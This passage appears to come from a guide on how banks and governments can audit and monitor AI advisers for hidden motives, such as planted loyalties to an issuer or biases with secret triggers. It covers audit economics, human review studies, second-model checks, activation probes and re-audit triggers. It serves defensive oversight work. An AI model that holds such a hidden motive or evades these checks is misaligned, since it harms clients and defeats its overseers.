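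The cost estimates help a bank judge whether an audit is worth buying, although even a high assurance level for the developer wouldn't settle whether that bank's adviser favours issuer A. Suppose a hidden motivation would cost the bank 50 million dollars, and finding it would avoid the whole loss. If the prior probability of a hidden motivation is 5%, an audit with 51.3% detection saves 0.05 × 0.513 × 50 million, or about 1.3 million dollars on average. An audit with 22.2% detection saves about 560,000 dollars, which is roughly the price of an AAL-1 engagement, not counting the cost of investigating false alarms.

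### Matching the decision to the finding

The bank can approve the adviser, narrow its use, add safeguards or refuse it:

| What the audit found | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing, using methods that found most planted motives in the same system | Approve, with checks after deployment |
| Nothing, but the methods are weak or untested, or the developer refused access | Narrow the use to tasks where a motive could do little harm |
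| An alarm without causal evidence | Narrow or delay the use while the auditor runs further tests |
| A confirmed bias with a known trigger | Add a safeguard, then test again |
| A planted loyalty, a goal, or a bias that survives the safeguard | Refuse |

Refusing every adviser that sets off an alarm would be wasteful, since about four alarms in five are false even at the higher detection rate. Suppose that a follow-up experiment confirms 80% of real motives and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, and that its errors are independent of the audit's. A positive result then raises the chance that the adviser has a hidden motive from 21% to about 81%, while a negative result lowers it to about 5%, where it was before the audit.

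Limiting an assistant's authority helps protect against motives that nobody has detected. A ministry can let an assistant extract prices and delivery dates from bids while officials do the scoring. A bank can let an assistant rank money-laundering alerts but not close them. These limits should cover the combined effect of many decisions as well as each single decision, because slight biases add up.

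### How well human review works

Reviewers often let bias through, even though human review is the most obvious safeguard. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 HR and banking professionals choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, yet participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those without AI leaned toward women, while those with the discriminatory model leaned toward men.

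Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't simply following the model. A bank therefore can't take frequent overrides as proof that its reviewers are removing a bias.

Reviewers do better when they can check the evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which the debtor had not responded. Students whose AI assistant highlighted supporting passages in the court files were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster than students without an assistant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

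The students had ten minutes per case, while the Los Angeles court's own attorneys had about four. The court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Checking quotations also catches errors only in what the assistant included, so a fund adviser's reviewers need to be able to search the library themselves for what it left out.

Other research suggests which reviewers to choose and what to give them. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators saw the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. They overrode it more selectively when they saw that those factors were inconsistent, which reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad loans. Frequent disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. An AI assistant's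 written reasons may be a poorer guide than those factors.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that officers at a small-business lender added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used soft information, such as impressions of a borrower. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. A sales manager who earns commission on issuer A's funds is therefore a poor choice to review the adviser.

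The evidence on excessive trust in AI advice is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't, with much weaker effects where experts did realistic versions of their own work. A bank can test its own reviewers by having them decide a random sample of cases before they see the adviser's recommendation, and by inserting some deliberately biased recommendations to see how many they catch.

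### A second model and a route of appeal

A second model from another developer is unlikely to share a loyalty that somebody planted in the first, but it may well share biases that both learned from similar text, such as a preference for famous companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

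*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a test question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. These errors reflected gaps in knowledge rather than hidden motives, but the results suggest using a second model to flag disagreements for a person to review, rather than to vote on the answer. The second model should work from the client's original file, because a memo by the first model may already be slanted.

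Appeals can correct individual decisions, and the law already gives some people a right to reasons for a decision or a review of it. But appeals are a poor way to discover bias, because many people never contest a decision. Worledge and colleagues report that only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond, and a client whose adviser steered them into a more expensive fund may never know they have a reason to contest it. The bank should therefore reopen a random sample of unchallenged decisions. Whoever hears an appeal should read the original documents before reading the assistant's summary.

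### Checks after deployment

The bank should keep complete records of prompts, retrieved documents and answers, and compare outcomes with those at approval. Suppose the fund adviser recommended issuer A to 30% of clients during the trial and now advises 1,000 clients a month. The standard error of the monthly share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

so chance alone will usually keep it between about 27% and 33%. A month at 36% deserves an explanation. Issuer A may have launched a better fund, which the bank can check by rerunning the matched pairs. In lending, the bank should track bad approvals and wrongful rejections separately, since a steady overall error rate can hide a shift from one to the other.

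If the bank has access to the model's activations, it can also run a probe for sponsorship on every recommendation, much as Barclays' analysts did for tool use. Most individual alerts will be false, so the bank should compare average scores across issuers and over time. If the model is closed, the contract could require the developer to run the probe and return only the score. The bank and the developer should keep that score out of the adviser's training, as Anthropic does with its own probes.

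Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. They suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major events, and automated monitoring for behaviour that can change daily. For an assistant in finance or government, these events should prompt a new audit or at least a partial one:

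- The developer changes the model, or the bank fine-tunes it again.
- Someone changes the instructions, search tools or document library in a way that could affect decisions.
- The assistant gains new powers or moves to a new kind of decision.
- The developer or a contractor acquires an interest in the outcome, for example through a sponsorship deal.
- Outcome statistics, internal monitoring or a whistleblower point to a possible motive.
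- Researchers publish a method that finds planted motives the original audit would have missed.

There is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be before it invalidates an audit. The bank can set its own threshold in advance, then rerun the saved prompts and matched pairs after every update and order a full audit if the gap between issuers moves by more than, say, 5 points. A small gap after an update doesn't rule out a new loyalty with a secret trigger, so the bank should order a new audit whenever the underlying model is replaced, whatever those tests find.
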